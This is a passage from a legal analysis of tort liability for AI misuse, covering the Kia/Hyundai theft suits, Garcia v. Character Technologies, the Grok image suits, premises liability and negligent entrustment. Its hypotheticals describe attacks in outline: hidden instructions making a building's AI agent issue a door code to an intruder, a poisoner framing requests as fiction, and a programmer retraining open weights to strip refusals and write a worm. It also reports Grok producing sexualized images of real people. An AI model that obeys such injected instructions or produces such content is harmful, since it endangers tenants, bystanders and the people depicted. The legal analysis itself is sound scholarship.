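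The negligence claim failed because the court treated the bombing as a superseding cause. The court found that the Second Restatement's exception for common temptations did not apply, because making such a bomb took hard-to-find ingredients and considerable skill, so very few people could have done it. An AI developer could not safely rely on this reasoning if its model gave unskilled people the missing skill, because the model would then increase the number of people able to commit the crime.

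### Kias and Hyundais

Suits over stolen cars have gone better for plaintiffs. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Hyundai and Kia made 14.3 million cars without adequate anti-theft devices from 2011 to 2022. Most other new cars had an engine immobilizer, which keeps a car from starting without the right key. According to Minnesota's attorney general, the two companies fitted immobilizers on cars they sold in Canada and Mexico but not widely in the United States (Fortune, 2025). Thieves found they could break open the ignition and turn the switch with a USB plug, and videos of the method spread online. In Minneapolis, thefts of the two makes rose 836 percent from 2021 to 2022.

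The most important ruling so far is *Qualitee Moshi v. Kia Motors Am., Inc* (2025), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Ohio. It combined two cases. In one, an unlicensed 15-year-old stole a Kia and killed Matthew Moshi while fleeing from the police. In the other, a 16-year-old joyriding in a stolen Hyundai badly injured Donald Strench. Both suits alleged that an immobilizer would have cost about $170 per car. By 2015, 96 percent of other makers' cars had one, compared with 26 percent of Kias and Hyundais.

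The trial judge had dismissed both suits by applying Ohio's cases on keys left in cars. Ohio's highest court had twice held that an owner who leaves the key in the ignition is not liable if a thief later crashes the car. In the second case, from 1985, the injured person offered government statistics showing that stolen cars tend to be in accidents. The court replied that relying on those statistics would make every owner an insurer for whatever a thief did.

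The Sixth Circuit voted two to one to allow the design-defect and warning claims to proceed. Judge Bloomekatz wrote that Ohio law assesses foreseeability from the defendant's position, and that a manufacturer must be an expert on its product. Car makers could be expected to know why a federal anti-theft standard existed. Regulators adopted it in 1968, citing evidence that 18.2 percent of stolen cars became involved in accidents. The court applied section 449 of the Second Restatement and reasoned that a thief's crash might well be one of the dangers that made the design defective, in which case it would not be a superseding cause.

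The plaintiffs said that the viral-video craze put the companies on notice, and the companies said that nobody could have predicted it. The court gave the videos no weight for either side, because they appeared after the companies had built these cars and because a maker can be liable without foreseeing exactly how an accident will come about.

Judge Murphy, dissenting in part, thought a missing immobilizer was legally the same as a key in the ignition, because each gave the thief an opportunity but neither caused him to drive recklessly. He also argued that federal judges should not expand liability under state law before the state's own courts do. Murphy has the better reading of the 1985 decision, which rested more on policy than on what owners could foresee. But the majority also relied on a later Ohio product liability statute, and he could not answer that argument from the old cases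 alone. The statute defines foreseeable risks as those a reasonable manufacturer should recognize. The majority added that when Ohio's courts made their rule, a careless owner might have had to pay the victim's entire loss. Since 2003 Ohio has allowed the loss to be divided in personal-injury cases.

Seventeen local governments also sued to recover what the thefts had cost them. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court allowed negligence claims under Wisconsin and Ohio law. Wisconsin recognizes a duty to everyone whom one's conduct foreseeably endangers. For Ohio, the panel relied on a 2002 case that Cincinnati brought against Beretta and other gun makers. In that case, the state's highest court rejected the argument that had won in *Hamilton* a year earlier. In Ohio, a maker's duty to design and sell its product carefully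 is separate from any duty to control criminals, so the plaintiff does not need a special relationship. The panel's decision is not binding precedent. Judge Bade dissented, arguing that the federal anti-theft standard was meant to let carmakers choose their own devices, so states could not require immobilizers.

The panel was unsure about New York law, so it asked the state's highest court whether the car makers had owed New York cities a duty. The court agreed to answer, and the business lobby urged it to reject any duty based on foreseeability alone. The case settled in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), so the court never decided whether *Hamilton* protects a company whose product, unlike the guns in that case, was allegedly defective.

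Much of the rest of the litigation has also ended in settlements:

- Car owners settled a class action for $145 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the deal in January 2026, as reported by Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*.
- In a settlement with state attorneys general, the companies agreed to put immobilizers in all future cars they sell in the United States and to offer owners free ignition protectors. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2025) lists these terms, along with up to $4.5 million for owners whose cars thieves damaged.
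- Kansas City settled in September 2026 as part of a nationwide agreement, according to a local television report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (2026).

About 200 insurers are still trying to recover more than $1 billion they paid out over the thefts, as Leong (2026) reports in *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup*. In 2023 the trial judge found it plausible that the missing devices had made the thefts foreseeable. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived the insurers' claims against the Korean parent companies. That ruling was about whether an American court has power over those companies, and Law360's *9th Circ. Says Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Can't Slip Theft MDL* notes that the trial court must now analyze that question further. None of these rulings or settlements established that the cars were defective.

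### Why the car suits survived

A cheap alternative design helped the car plaintiffs a great deal. Competitors already used immobilizers, so nobody had to speculate about whether they worked or what they cost. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* had no comparable part to point to, because they had lost their product claims before trial and were challenging the makers' sales practices. But an alternative design is not enough by itself, since the Port Authority also proposed one and lost.

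How much the misusers altered each product explains more of the difference between the cars and the fertilizer. The bombers had to turn the fertilizer into another substance. The car thieves broke an ignition but still used the car for driving, and the weakness they exploited had been there since the car was made.

Courts also mention the distance between the sale and the crime, although this factor is less reliable. Many Kias were stolen years after they were sold, and the owners had no connection with the thieves. The Sixth Circuit noted that Ohio requires a reasonably direct chain of causation as well as foreseeability, but the car makers had not contested directness. Distance probably matters most when the plaintiff objects to how a company sold a sound product, because each later seller and buyer then has a chance to prevent the misuse. It probably matters less when the plaintiff objects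 to a design flaw, because the flaw stays in the product when it is resold.

The outcome also depended on state law. Ohio let Cincinnati sue gun makers on claims much like those New York had rejected.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

These comparisons can help a victim of AI misuse only if a court accepts that AI is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods sold commercially, plus other things whose distribution and use are similar enough. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida applied that definition to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies and Google, which had supplied it with technology, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking with invented personalities on the Character.AI app.

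The court refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. At that stage it had to assume that her factual allegations were true. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, explains that the judge distinguished the app from the conversations on it. The app could be a product with design defects, such as the lack of age checks and the cues that made characters seem human, but the ideas expressed in the conversations could not be a product. In the same way, the paper and binding of a book of sonnets are a product, but the poems are not.

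Google could be liable as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its part is itself defective, or if it substantially helps build the part into a finished product and the combination is defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its language model, hardware and cloud services, and that the model gave the characters their human-like qualities. The developer in the door-code case might avoid the second kind of liability if it only sold the management company access to a standard model, but it would be more likely to be liable if its engineers had helped set up the agent.

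On negligence, the court held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty. Under Florida law, a defendant owes a duty if its conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk," which is an easy test for plaintiffs to meet. Garcia pointed to research on the dangers of human-like chatbots, some of it by the defendants. A New York judge following *Hamilton* would have required more than foreseeability.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The judge allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed any of these rulings.

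*Garcia* offers limited support to victims of misuse, because Setzer was the app's user and nobody had manipulated it to hurt him. The man in the poisoning case would be complaining about information that the chatbot gave to someone else. The developer would cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. The injured man would answer that he is complaining about weak safeguards, which are a feature of the software, and that a book can't be designed to distinguish between harmless and malicious readers. The *Garcia* judge's distinction leaves room for that answer, which is untested.

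### What is an alternative design for a model?

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers has many possible alternative designs. It could train the model to refuse more reliably, add a second model to screen requests and answers, or limit dangerous subjects to users whose identity it has checked. Ramakrishnan accepts that a model's system prompt, its standing instructions, is plausibly part of its design. If rival chatbots refused the poisoner's request when he presented it as fiction, their safeguards would serve the same purpose as other car makers' immobilizers.

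Developers of hosted models can keep records of conversations, so the victim's expert could send the poisoner's messages to a better-protected system and see whether it refused. A refusal would not prove that the poisoner would have given up, but it would be better evidence than most plaintiffs have about what might have happened.

The developer would reply that stricter safeguards also turn away honest novelists, nurses and toxicologists. Under section 2(b), that loss of usefulness weighs against requiring them. An immobilizer hardly inconveniences a car's owner, while a filter that blocks every mention of poison makes a chatbot less useful to many people. The victim would have a stronger case for a narrower filter, such as one that reacts to a request for help choosing a poison and building an alibi.

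Open-weight models are a harder case. The dental clinic in the worm case could argue that the developer should have kept the weights private and offered access through its own computers. The developer would reply that this is a different product. The Restatement discusses a similar dispute about a toy gun that shoots hard pellets. A gun that shoots soft pellets or water may be a reasonable alternative, unless buyers care so much about realism that the court should compare only guns that shoot hard pellets. A court would have to decide whether users of an open-weight model care as much about being able to download and modify it. Many researchers and companies would say that they do.

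The clinic could also propose changes that leave the weights public. The developer could have removed material on writing malicious software from the training data, or used training methods that make refusals harder to undo. These changes resemble the additives in the fertilizer cases, and the clinic would need evidence that they work against someone who has the weights and time to experiment.

If a court followed *Robinson*, the programmer's removal of the refusals through retraining would be a substantial alteration, and the developer would win even if it had expected people to do this. The clinic's best reply is *Lopez*, because a developer that publishes weights so that people can modify them looks more like the maker of a forklift with a removable guard. The amount of work the retraining took would matter too. A few hours with free tools is closer to breaking an ignition than to making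 a bomb, particularly if the model could already write the worm and the programmer only removed its refusals.

Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if its weights are public, because no company has a record of the use. A developer may therefore reduce its legal exposure by releasing the weights publicly, even though this is the riskier method of release.

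### The Grok image suits

Suits over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, raise fewer problems of alteration and distance. Around the start of 2026, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and it often did. In January, Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued xAI in New York. She alleged that Grok had made such images of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14, and kept doing so after she complained. She also claimed that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. xAI responded with its own suit in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there. The same month, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in California that also included product liability claims.

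If the allegations are true, these plaintiffs have advantages that plaintiffs in the gun and fertilizer cases lacked. The users did not alter the product, and Grok itself produced the harmful images within moments of a request, on computers that the company controlled. An alternative design was also available, since X announced in mid-January that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the original design was defective, but plaintiffs can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

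The greatest obstacle for plaintiffs may be the type of harm they suffered. Product liability developed around physical injury and property damage, and courts often reject claims for emotional harm alone. The duty Ramakrishnan proposes for victims of fraud by AI agents would also cover emotional injury, so it could help plaintiffs with only emotional harm if courts adopted it.

### Should courts treat AI as a product?

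Ramakrishnan's main objection is that product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed commercially. Several of the most serious risks from AI do not fit:

- **Stolen weights.** If an employee steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people, the developer has not sold or distributed anything. The same is true if a foreign government intercepts a model on its way to a classified test.
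- **Free releases.** A company that gives away its weights to promote its other services has arguably made a commercial distribution. One that releases them without any commercial motive almost certainly has not.
- **Private testing.** A developer might judge a model too dangerous to release and lend it to an outside tester, from whom a dishonest employee steals it.
- **Internal use.** A company might use an unreleased model to sell its other products on message boards. If the model encourages a reader's delusions about his brother and the reader attacks him, the brother has no product claim.

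Courts could stretch the definition to cover these cases, but Ramakrishnan warns that if a free release counted as a distribution, a hobbyist who built the model into a free app could be liable along with the developer.

Ramakrishnan would rely on negligence to fill the gaps in product liability. For stolen models he cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that a laboratory working with anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. But this solution depends on the state, because it assumes the general duty of care in the Third Restatement, which Delaware and some other states have rejected. In those states, a victim who falls outside product liability might have no claim.

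Ramakrishnan's other objection is that asking jurors about "an alternative design" may confuse them if the developer tested too little or failed to notice that a user was planning a crime. An engineer designs an ignition directly, but an automated process of trial and error finds a model's weights, and the developer then tests the result. Under a negligence instruction, jurors would directly consider what a careful company would have done. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favors product liability for AI, has replied that plaintiffs can cite a developer's choices about training data and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks jurors would misjudge the importance of those choices.

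The case for product liability is strongest for commercial chatbots and agents. Makers have long owed bystanders a duty to design products safely, so the victim may avoid much of the dispute over duty that ended *Hamilton*. In California, the developer would have to justify its design. A victim could also sue the deployer that supplied the product to its customers, which helps if the developer is abroad or insolvent. Some courts have begun to treat software as a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and a federal judge has said the same of some features of social media platforms. A California state judge disagreed about social media in 2023, but let the negligence claims continue.

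Classifying a chatbot as a product can also hurt plaintiffs. Ohio's product liability statute replaces many older claims. In June 2025, the trial judge in the car litigation ruled that it barred five Ohio cities' negligence claims (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*). The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Ohio law eight days later concerned only whether the companies owed a duty. A victim in Ohio who persuades a court that a chatbot is a product could therefore lose the negligence claim and have to win under the statute.

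The European Union has settled the question in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a company cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage. This rule would help the man in the poisoning case if he could prove that the chatbot was defective. It would not help the dental clinic, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, so it leaves one of the gaps that Ramakrishnan found in American law.

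## When must a business guard against criminals on its premises, and does the rule reach AI services?

In the door-code case, the intruder attacked the tenant in a building that the management company controlled, so she can rely on premises liability, the part of negligence law that covers injuries on land and in buildings. She may therefore not need to show that the AI agent was a defective product.

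Landlords, hotels and shops often have to protect people from crimes by strangers, because they control the premises and have a relationship with the people they let in. A business that runs an AI service has some of the same control, but many of the people the service could hurt have never dealt with the business.

### The landlord's duty

Sarah Kline moved into a 585-unit apartment building in Washington, D.C., in 1959. A doorman guarded the main entrance day and night, and an employee at the lobby desk could see everyone who used the elevators. By the middle of 1966, the doorman was gone, the desk was often empty, and one side door often stayed unlocked all night. Assaults and robberies of tenants were increasing, and Kline had urged the landlord to secure the building. That November, an intruder attacked and robbed her just outside her apartment, two months after a similar attack on another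 tenant.

In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the landlord, reasoning that tenants could put stronger locks on their own doors, but only the landlord could guard the entrances and hallways, which the police do not patrol. The court wrote that a landlord is "no insurer of his tenants' safety, but he certainly is no bystander." It compared the landlord's duty to those that hotels owe guests, employers owe employees and hospitals owe patients. In each relationship, people lose some of their ability to protect themselves by submitting to someone else's control.

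The landlord had cited a New Jersey decision in which the judges warned that crime is foreseeable almost anywhere, so a duty based on foreseeability would force every shop and factory to hire guards. The D.C. Circuit replied that this confused foreseeable crimes with merely possible ones, and that the crimes in Kline's building were probable and predictable.

The court measured the landlord's care against the security it had provided when Kline moved in. The landlord could change its methods, for example by replacing some staff with an intercom and an automatic lock, but it had to keep the building about as secure as before. The tenant in the door-code case could use this reasoning if the management company had replaced a front-desk clerk with an AI agent that was easier to fool.

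Some states give tenants less protection. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a casebook chapter, reprints *Walls v. Oxford Management* (1993), in which a man sexually assaulted a woman in her parked car at a New Hampshire apartment complex. Over the previous two years, there had been eleven car thefts and dozens of other property crimes at the complex, but no reported attacks on people. The state's highest court held that landlords do not have a duty to protect tenants from crime merely because they are landlords or could foresee the crime. It recognized a duty only if the landlord was responsible for a known defect that foreseeably made crime more likely, or had undertaken to provide security. Even then, a landlord who installs outdoor lights must keep them working but need not add patrols.

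In New Hampshire, the tenant would therefore compare the agent to a broken deadbolt and would have to show that the company knew the agent could be fooled. She could also argue that the company undertook to provide security by screening visitors, and so had to screen them with reasonable care.

### Four tests of foreseeability

Courts that recognize a duty still disagree about how much warning a business must have had. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart* (1999), the Louisiana Supreme Court compared four approaches and ruled that a Sam's Club had no duty to post guards in its parking lot. An armed robber had hidden under Shirley Posecai's car outside the store and taken about $19,000 worth of property, according to PastPaperHero's case summary, *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*. Quimbee's *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* reports three robberies on the store's property in the previous six and a half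 years and 83 similar offenses on the same block.

In *Bass v. GOPAL, INC* (2011), the Supreme Court of South Carolina discussed the same four tests, and the facts of the case show how they differ. One evening, a man knocked three times at the motel room Gerald Bass shared with a coworker. At the third knock the coworker opened the door, and the man demanded money and shot Bass in the leg. Bass could not produce any record of earlier crimes at the motel, but he had a commercial crime forecast that put the risk of crimes against people there at 3.5 times the national average.

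Under the **specific threat** test, a business must act only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a crime is happening or about to happen. Virginia courts have required "notice of a specific danger just prior to the assault." Bass would lose, because he had no evidence that the motel knew about the man at his door. Several courts have abandoned this test because it requires so little of businesses.

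Under the **prior similar incidents** test, the plaintiff must point to earlier crimes on or near the property. Bass would lose under this test too, and the lower courts had in effect ruled against him on this ground. In 1985, California's highest court objected that under this test "the first victim always loses." Courts that apply it disagree about what counts as similar. An Illinois court held that earlier property crimes did not make assaults on customers foreseeable, while a New York court accepted earlier crimes of any type.

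Under the **all-the-circumstances** test, judges consider the property's location, layout and condition, along with any earlier crimes. Bass's case would probably reach a jury, because he had the forecast and could point out that his door opened directly to the outside. Critics say the test can require expensive security from any business in a high-crime area, and may lead shops to leave the neighborhoods that most need them.

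Under the **balancing test**, the more foreseeable the crime, the more the business must spend to prevent it. The South Carolina court adopted this test and held that the forecast was barely enough evidence that the crime was foreseeable, so the motel might need inexpensive measures, such as better lighting, locks or cameras, but not guards. Bass still lost because his own expert had found the lighting and door hardware adequate, and had conceded that a motel with no earlier incidents lacked enough information to justify spending heavily on cameras or guards.

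Bass would lose under three of the four tests, but the choice of test could still matter in a slightly different case. If the lock on his door had been broken and the robber had forced his way in, Bass might have won under the balancing test but would still have lost under the prior-incidents test.

### Matching the precaution to the risk

California courts weigh the expense of a precaution against how foreseeable the crime was. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a man with a knife raped a woman at the photo shop where she worked. She sued the owners of the shopping center for failing to provide security patrols. The California Supreme Court ruled for the owners, reasoning that because guards are expensive, a landowner needs them only if violent crime is highly foreseeable. The court added that a plaintiff can rarely show this without evidence of earlier, similar crimes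 on the property.

Louisiana applies the same sliding scale. The decision in Posecai's case, as quoted by FindLaw, requires "a very high degree of foreseeability" before a business must provide security guards, but less for cameras, fencing or better lighting.

The Supreme Court of California's *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005) concerned much less burdensome precautions. Michael Delgado's wife told a guard at a bar that a fight was likely between her husband and a group of men who had been staring at him. The guard agreed and asked the couple to leave. The men followed, and a larger group beat Delgado in the parking lot. The bar had no duty to hire guards, because it had no history of similar attacks. But once its guard expected a fight, he had to take simple steps, such as trying to stop the men from following Delgado or checking that a second guard was at his post outside.

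The duty in *Delgado* arose because the danger was already apparent. Advocate Magazine's *Premises accountability* separates the duty to respond to an imminent or actual crime from the duties to prevent and warn of crime. In a companion case, the same court held that restaurant employees could have a duty to call 911 when they saw an attack in the parking lot.

Judges and lawyers disagree about whether balancing should help decide if a business has a duty. Indiana's highest court rejected balancing because deciding whether a precaution was worth its cost is normally the jury's job. Florida's legislature tried to make the answer more predictable for convenience stores. Under *Limitation on premises liability* (The Florida Senate, 1999), a store that substantially adopted a list of security measures gained a presumption against liability for crimes by outsiders.

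### *Hoyt v. Gutterz Bowl*

Courts that follow the Third Restatement leave foreseeability to the jury in these cases too. Under section 40, a business that opens its premises to the public owes reasonable care to everyone lawfully there, even when a third party creates the danger.

The Iowa Supreme Court applied section 40 in *Hoyt v. Gutterz Bowl & Lounge L.L.C.* (2013). Curtis Hoyt and a coworker had been drinking and taunting another customer, Curtis Knapp, who stayed quiet. A waitress stopped serving the two men, and the owner, worried that a fight might start, told them to leave. Someone then knocked Hoyt unconscious in the parking lot. Knapp admitted striking him but claimed self-defense.

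The trial judge had dismissed the claim against the bar because the staff had reason to expect Hoyt to attack Knapp, but not to expect Knapp to attack Hoyt. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three. The majority held that the bar owed Hoyt reasonable care and that a jury could find the attack foreseeable, since the owner had feared a fight. Jurors would also decide whether the bar should have called the police, walked Hoyt to his vehicle or checked where Knapp was.

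Justice Waterman, dissenting, argued that the bar acted sensibly by ejecting the troublemaker. He pointed out that the majority cited no case holding a property owner liable on equivalent facts, and that Knapp had not raised his voice. His account of what the bar could have expected is persuasive, but lawyers usually make that kind of argument to a jury.

### Which victims does the duty protect?

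A business may not be liable for a foreseeable crime if it could not have foreseen the victim. In *Mellon Mortgage v. Holder* (1999), a Houston police officer stopped a woman for a traffic violation late at night. He told her to follow him to a parking garage several blocks away and sexually assaulted her there. She sued the garage's owner for failing to keep intruders out. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the owner, although no opinion had majority support. According to the lead opinion, even if crime in the garage was foreseeable, the owner could not have anticipated a victim whom an officer would stop blocks away and lead there.

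This reasoning comes from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a New York case that the CALI chapter also reprints. Railroad guards jostled a passenger and knocked a package of fireworks onto the tracks. The explosion toppled scales onto a woman farther down the platform. Judge Cardozo wrote that the railroad had not been negligent toward her, because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away.

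A business can also have no duty to protect a victim because of the victim's own conduct. In the Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Catherine Evans, et al. v Abubaker, Inc., et al*, a man hit another in the face outside a convenience store, and the other man shot him dead. The store was in a high-crime area, and there had been another shooting in its parking lot that year. The court held that the store had a duty to protect its customers, but not to protect a man from the consequences of a battery he had chosen to commit.

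In the door-code case, the tenant is an obvious victim of the wrongly issued code, and so is a friend staying in her apartment. But if the stolen laptop contained her employer's trade secrets and the intruder sold them to a competitor, the employer would have much more trouble showing that the management company owed it a duty.

### Stolen data

Businesses also guard information that criminals want. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen personal and financial information about roughly 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system, and used some of it to file false tax returns. UPMC had required its employees to supply the information, and they alleged that it stored the information without adequate encryption or firewalls.

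Pennsylvania's highest court let the employees sue for negligence. It reasoned that UPMC had created a risk by collecting the data and keeping it on insecure computers connected to the internet, so the ordinary duty of reasonable care applied and the court did not need to create a new duty to protect people from criminals. The hackers' crime did not excuse UPMC, since a company in its position should realize that thieves might exploit poor security. The court also held that the employees could recover purely financial losses, because the duty existed independently of any contract.

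The Georgia Supreme Court took a narrower view the next year in *Department of Labor v. McConnell*. A state employee had mistakenly emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet containing the Social Security numbers of 4,757 others. The court dismissed the negligence claim, holding that Georgia law recognizes no general duty to avoid exposing others to unreasonable risks. The case did not involve hacking, but the ruling removed the broad duty on which many data-breach plaintiffs had relied.

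Georgia plaintiffs can still sue if they have a closer relationship with the business. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court applying Georgia law let a former employee sue an airport retailer after a ransomware attack exposed his Social Security number, which the retailer had obtained as his employer. The court distinguished *McConnell* and found it plausible that a large company holding so much sensitive data could have foreseen an attack.

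European Union law is more favorable to victims. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that if hackers steal personal data from an organization, the organization must prove that its security was appropriate. It does not avoid paying compensation merely because outsiders committed the crime. In *Warren v. DSG Retail* (2021), by contrast, an English High Court judge rejected a negligence claim over a cyberattack on a retailer because data protection legislation already governed the company's duties.

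*Dittman* applies quite directly to deployers of AI agents. A business that lets an agent read its customers' files has chosen to store and expose them in a particular way, much as UPMC did. If a manipulator uses prompt injection to make the agent email him those files, the agent is another route to the data. The decision could also help the tenant if the intruder had stolen her deposit instead of attacking her, because a Pennsylvania court would not reject her claim just because the loss was financial.

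### AI services as premises

Plaintiffs have already tried to extend premises liability to the internet. In *Doe v. MySpace*, a 13-year-old girl lied about her age to join the social network, and a 19-year-old man who contacted her there later sexually assaulted her in person. A federal trial judge in Texas dismissed her suit in 2007, declining to apply premises cases to the internet, particularly because MySpace was free to use. An appeals court upheld the dismissal under a federal immunity statute without deciding whether MySpace owed her a duty.

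The point about price is weak because a free service can still profit from its users, just as a shop benefits from visitors who have not yet bought anything. The location of the crime is a better reason for caution. MySpace did not control the place where the man assaulted the girl, while the landlord in *Kline* controlled the hallway.

The tenant does not have this problem, because the intruder attacked her inside a building that the management company ran. The agent was part of the building's security, like a doorman or an intercom. The reasons for the duty in *Kline* also apply to the agent, because the company decides whose email it reads, which doors it can open and whether an employee must approve each code. The tenant controls none of this, and an extra lock on her own door will not help if the agent gives out a code for it.

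If outsiders had already tricked the agent into issuing codes, she could satisfy even the prior-incidents test. Her case would be harder if hidden instructions had fooled similar agents at other companies but nobody had attacked this one. Judges applying that test usually look for crimes on or near the same property, because the risk of robbery varies from street to street. The risk of prompt injection depends more on how an agent works than on where its owner is, so an attack on a distant company that uses the same model with similar permissions may be better evidence than a nearby burglary.

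Whether an earlier incident counts as similar should also depend on the weakness the attacker exploited. Suppose hidden text had once made the agent reveal a tenant's telephone number. The company would then have known that strangers could give orders to an agent that could also open doors. A court that distinguishes strictly between types of crime might still say that a privacy breach gives no warning of a beating.

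Under the balancing test, the tenant would do best to propose inexpensive precautions. The company could limit codes to expected visitors or ask an employee to approve unusual requests. Either would cost far less than having staff read every email. If the company's own monitoring detected an attack under way, *Delgado* would support a duty to take a simple step, such as suspending the agent's access to door codes.

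The analogy is much weaker in the poisoning case. Premises law mainly protects visitors from outsiders and each other. The poisoner was the visitor, and his partner had never used the chatbot or depended on its developer for protection, so the relationship that justified the duty in *Kline* is missing. The partner could still argue, as the employees did in *Dittman*, that the company created the risk through its own conduct, but that argument does not depend on premises liability.

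The developer in the door-code case also differs from a landlord. It runs the model on its own computers and can cut off a customer, but it did not decide that the agent should control the doors, and the tenant was not its customer. It is more like the firm that supplied the intercom. The tenant would have a better premises claim if the developer had agreed to monitor this particular agent for attacks, because courts often require those who take on security to provide it carefully.

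A developer that releases a model's weights has even less in common with a landlord. In his dissent in *Hoyt*, Justice Waterman described an earlier Iowa case in which an electrical subcontractor finished its work and returned control of locked equipment to the owner. Six days later, the equipment electrocuted a worker. The court dismissed his claim against the subcontractor, partly because liability follows control. The developer in the worm case could argue that it, too, had given up control before the programmer wrote the worm.

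That precedent would not fully protect the developer. The Iowa court also relied on the lack of evidence that the subcontractor's work was defective, and the dental clinic would argue that the model was unsafe when the developer released it. The subcontractor was also returning equipment to its owner, while the developer chose to give strangers something they did not already have. The clinic's complaint is about that choice, and premises cases have little bearing on it.

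## Can giving access to an AI model be negligent entrustment?

Negligent entrustment is the tort of letting someone use a dangerous thing when one knows or should know that the person is unfit to use it safely. If a man hands his car keys to a plainly drunk friend who then runs over a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the man as well as the driver, even if she has never met them. Her claim rests on his control of the car, so she does not need the kind of relationship a tenant has with a landlord. This makes the tort attractive to someone like the injured partner in the poisoning case, who had no dealings with the company that ran the chatbot.

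### The elements

Most courts start from section 390 of the Second Restatement, under which the victim must prove four things:

- **Supply.** The defendant supplied a thing for another person's use, either directly or through someone else.
- **A thing that can do harm.** Section 390 covers any "chattel," meaning a movable object. Most cases involve cars or guns, but Howard (1988), in *The Negligent Commercial Transaction Tort*, also lists suits over tar kettles, a construction crane and a railroad engine.
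- **Known unfitness.** The supplier knew, or had reason to know, that this person was likely to use the thing in an unreasonably dangerous way.
- **Resulting harm.** The misuse physically harmed the user or someone else whom the supplier should have expected it to endanger. A person who loses only money to a fraud is therefore outside the rule.

A skilled user can still be unfit. A comment to section 390 counts as unfit a person who could use the thing safely but has "a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it." The poisoner fits that description, even though he used the chatbot skillfully.

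The third element separates this tort from general carelessness about who buys a product. The victims in *Hamilton* said that gun makers had distributed their guns carelessly, but did not accuse them of knowing anything about a particular buyer. On the first element, Goldberg and Zipursky cite a federal ruling that a mother who left her car keys on a table had not entrusted the car to the son who stole them. By that reasoning, a developer does not entrust a model to someone who steals its weights.

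### Three cases

The great-aunt in the Vermont case that Robert Rabin discussed was Luella Wilson, an elderly widow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue* recounts that she lent her grandnephew $6,300 for a car, and that a few weeks later he drove it off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana. His injured passenger, Mark Vince, sued her and won a $950,000 verdict.

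Wilson knew that her grandnephew had no license, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. She had told the car salesman about the license and the tests. The trial judge threw out the claims against the salesman and the dealership, but the state's highest court ruled that a jury should have heard those too. Wilson had never owned the car, but Mahady (1989), writing for the court in *Vince v. Wilson*, treated a defendant's relationship to the thing as only one factor, and less important than what the defendant knew about the person receiving it.

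*Vince* is an unusually broad decision. Goldberg and Zipursky cite courts in nine other states that have refused to hold people liable merely for helping to pay for someone else's car.

In the second case, the defendant sold the dangerous thing itself. In 1987, Thomas Knapp, who by his own account had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer that day, bought a rifle and bullets at a Florida K-Mart. He then followed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, rammed the car she was in and shot her, leaving her quadriplegic. The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk, but Knapp's handwriting was so illegible that the clerk filled out the federal firearms form for him and had him initial the answers. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (reprinted by FindLaw), the Florida Supreme Court held that a store can be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knows is drunk. The court noted that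 K-Mart's policy prohibited such sales. A developer's usage policies and published risk assessments could similarly help a victim show that the company understood the danger.

The court distinguished a Michigan case in which the buyer took ammunition from a self-service shelf without help. Signing up for a chatbot is more like the Michigan purchase, because the user usually doesn't deal with an employee.

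The seller in the third case had much clearer notice. In June 2012, Janet Delana called a Missouri gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She explained that Weathers was severely mentally ill and had attempted suicide after buying a gun there the month before. She gave the manager her daughter's full name, birthdate and social security number. Two days later the manager sold Weathers a gun, and within an hour she used it to kill her father. The shop's owner had told employees never to refuse a buyer who passed the background check.

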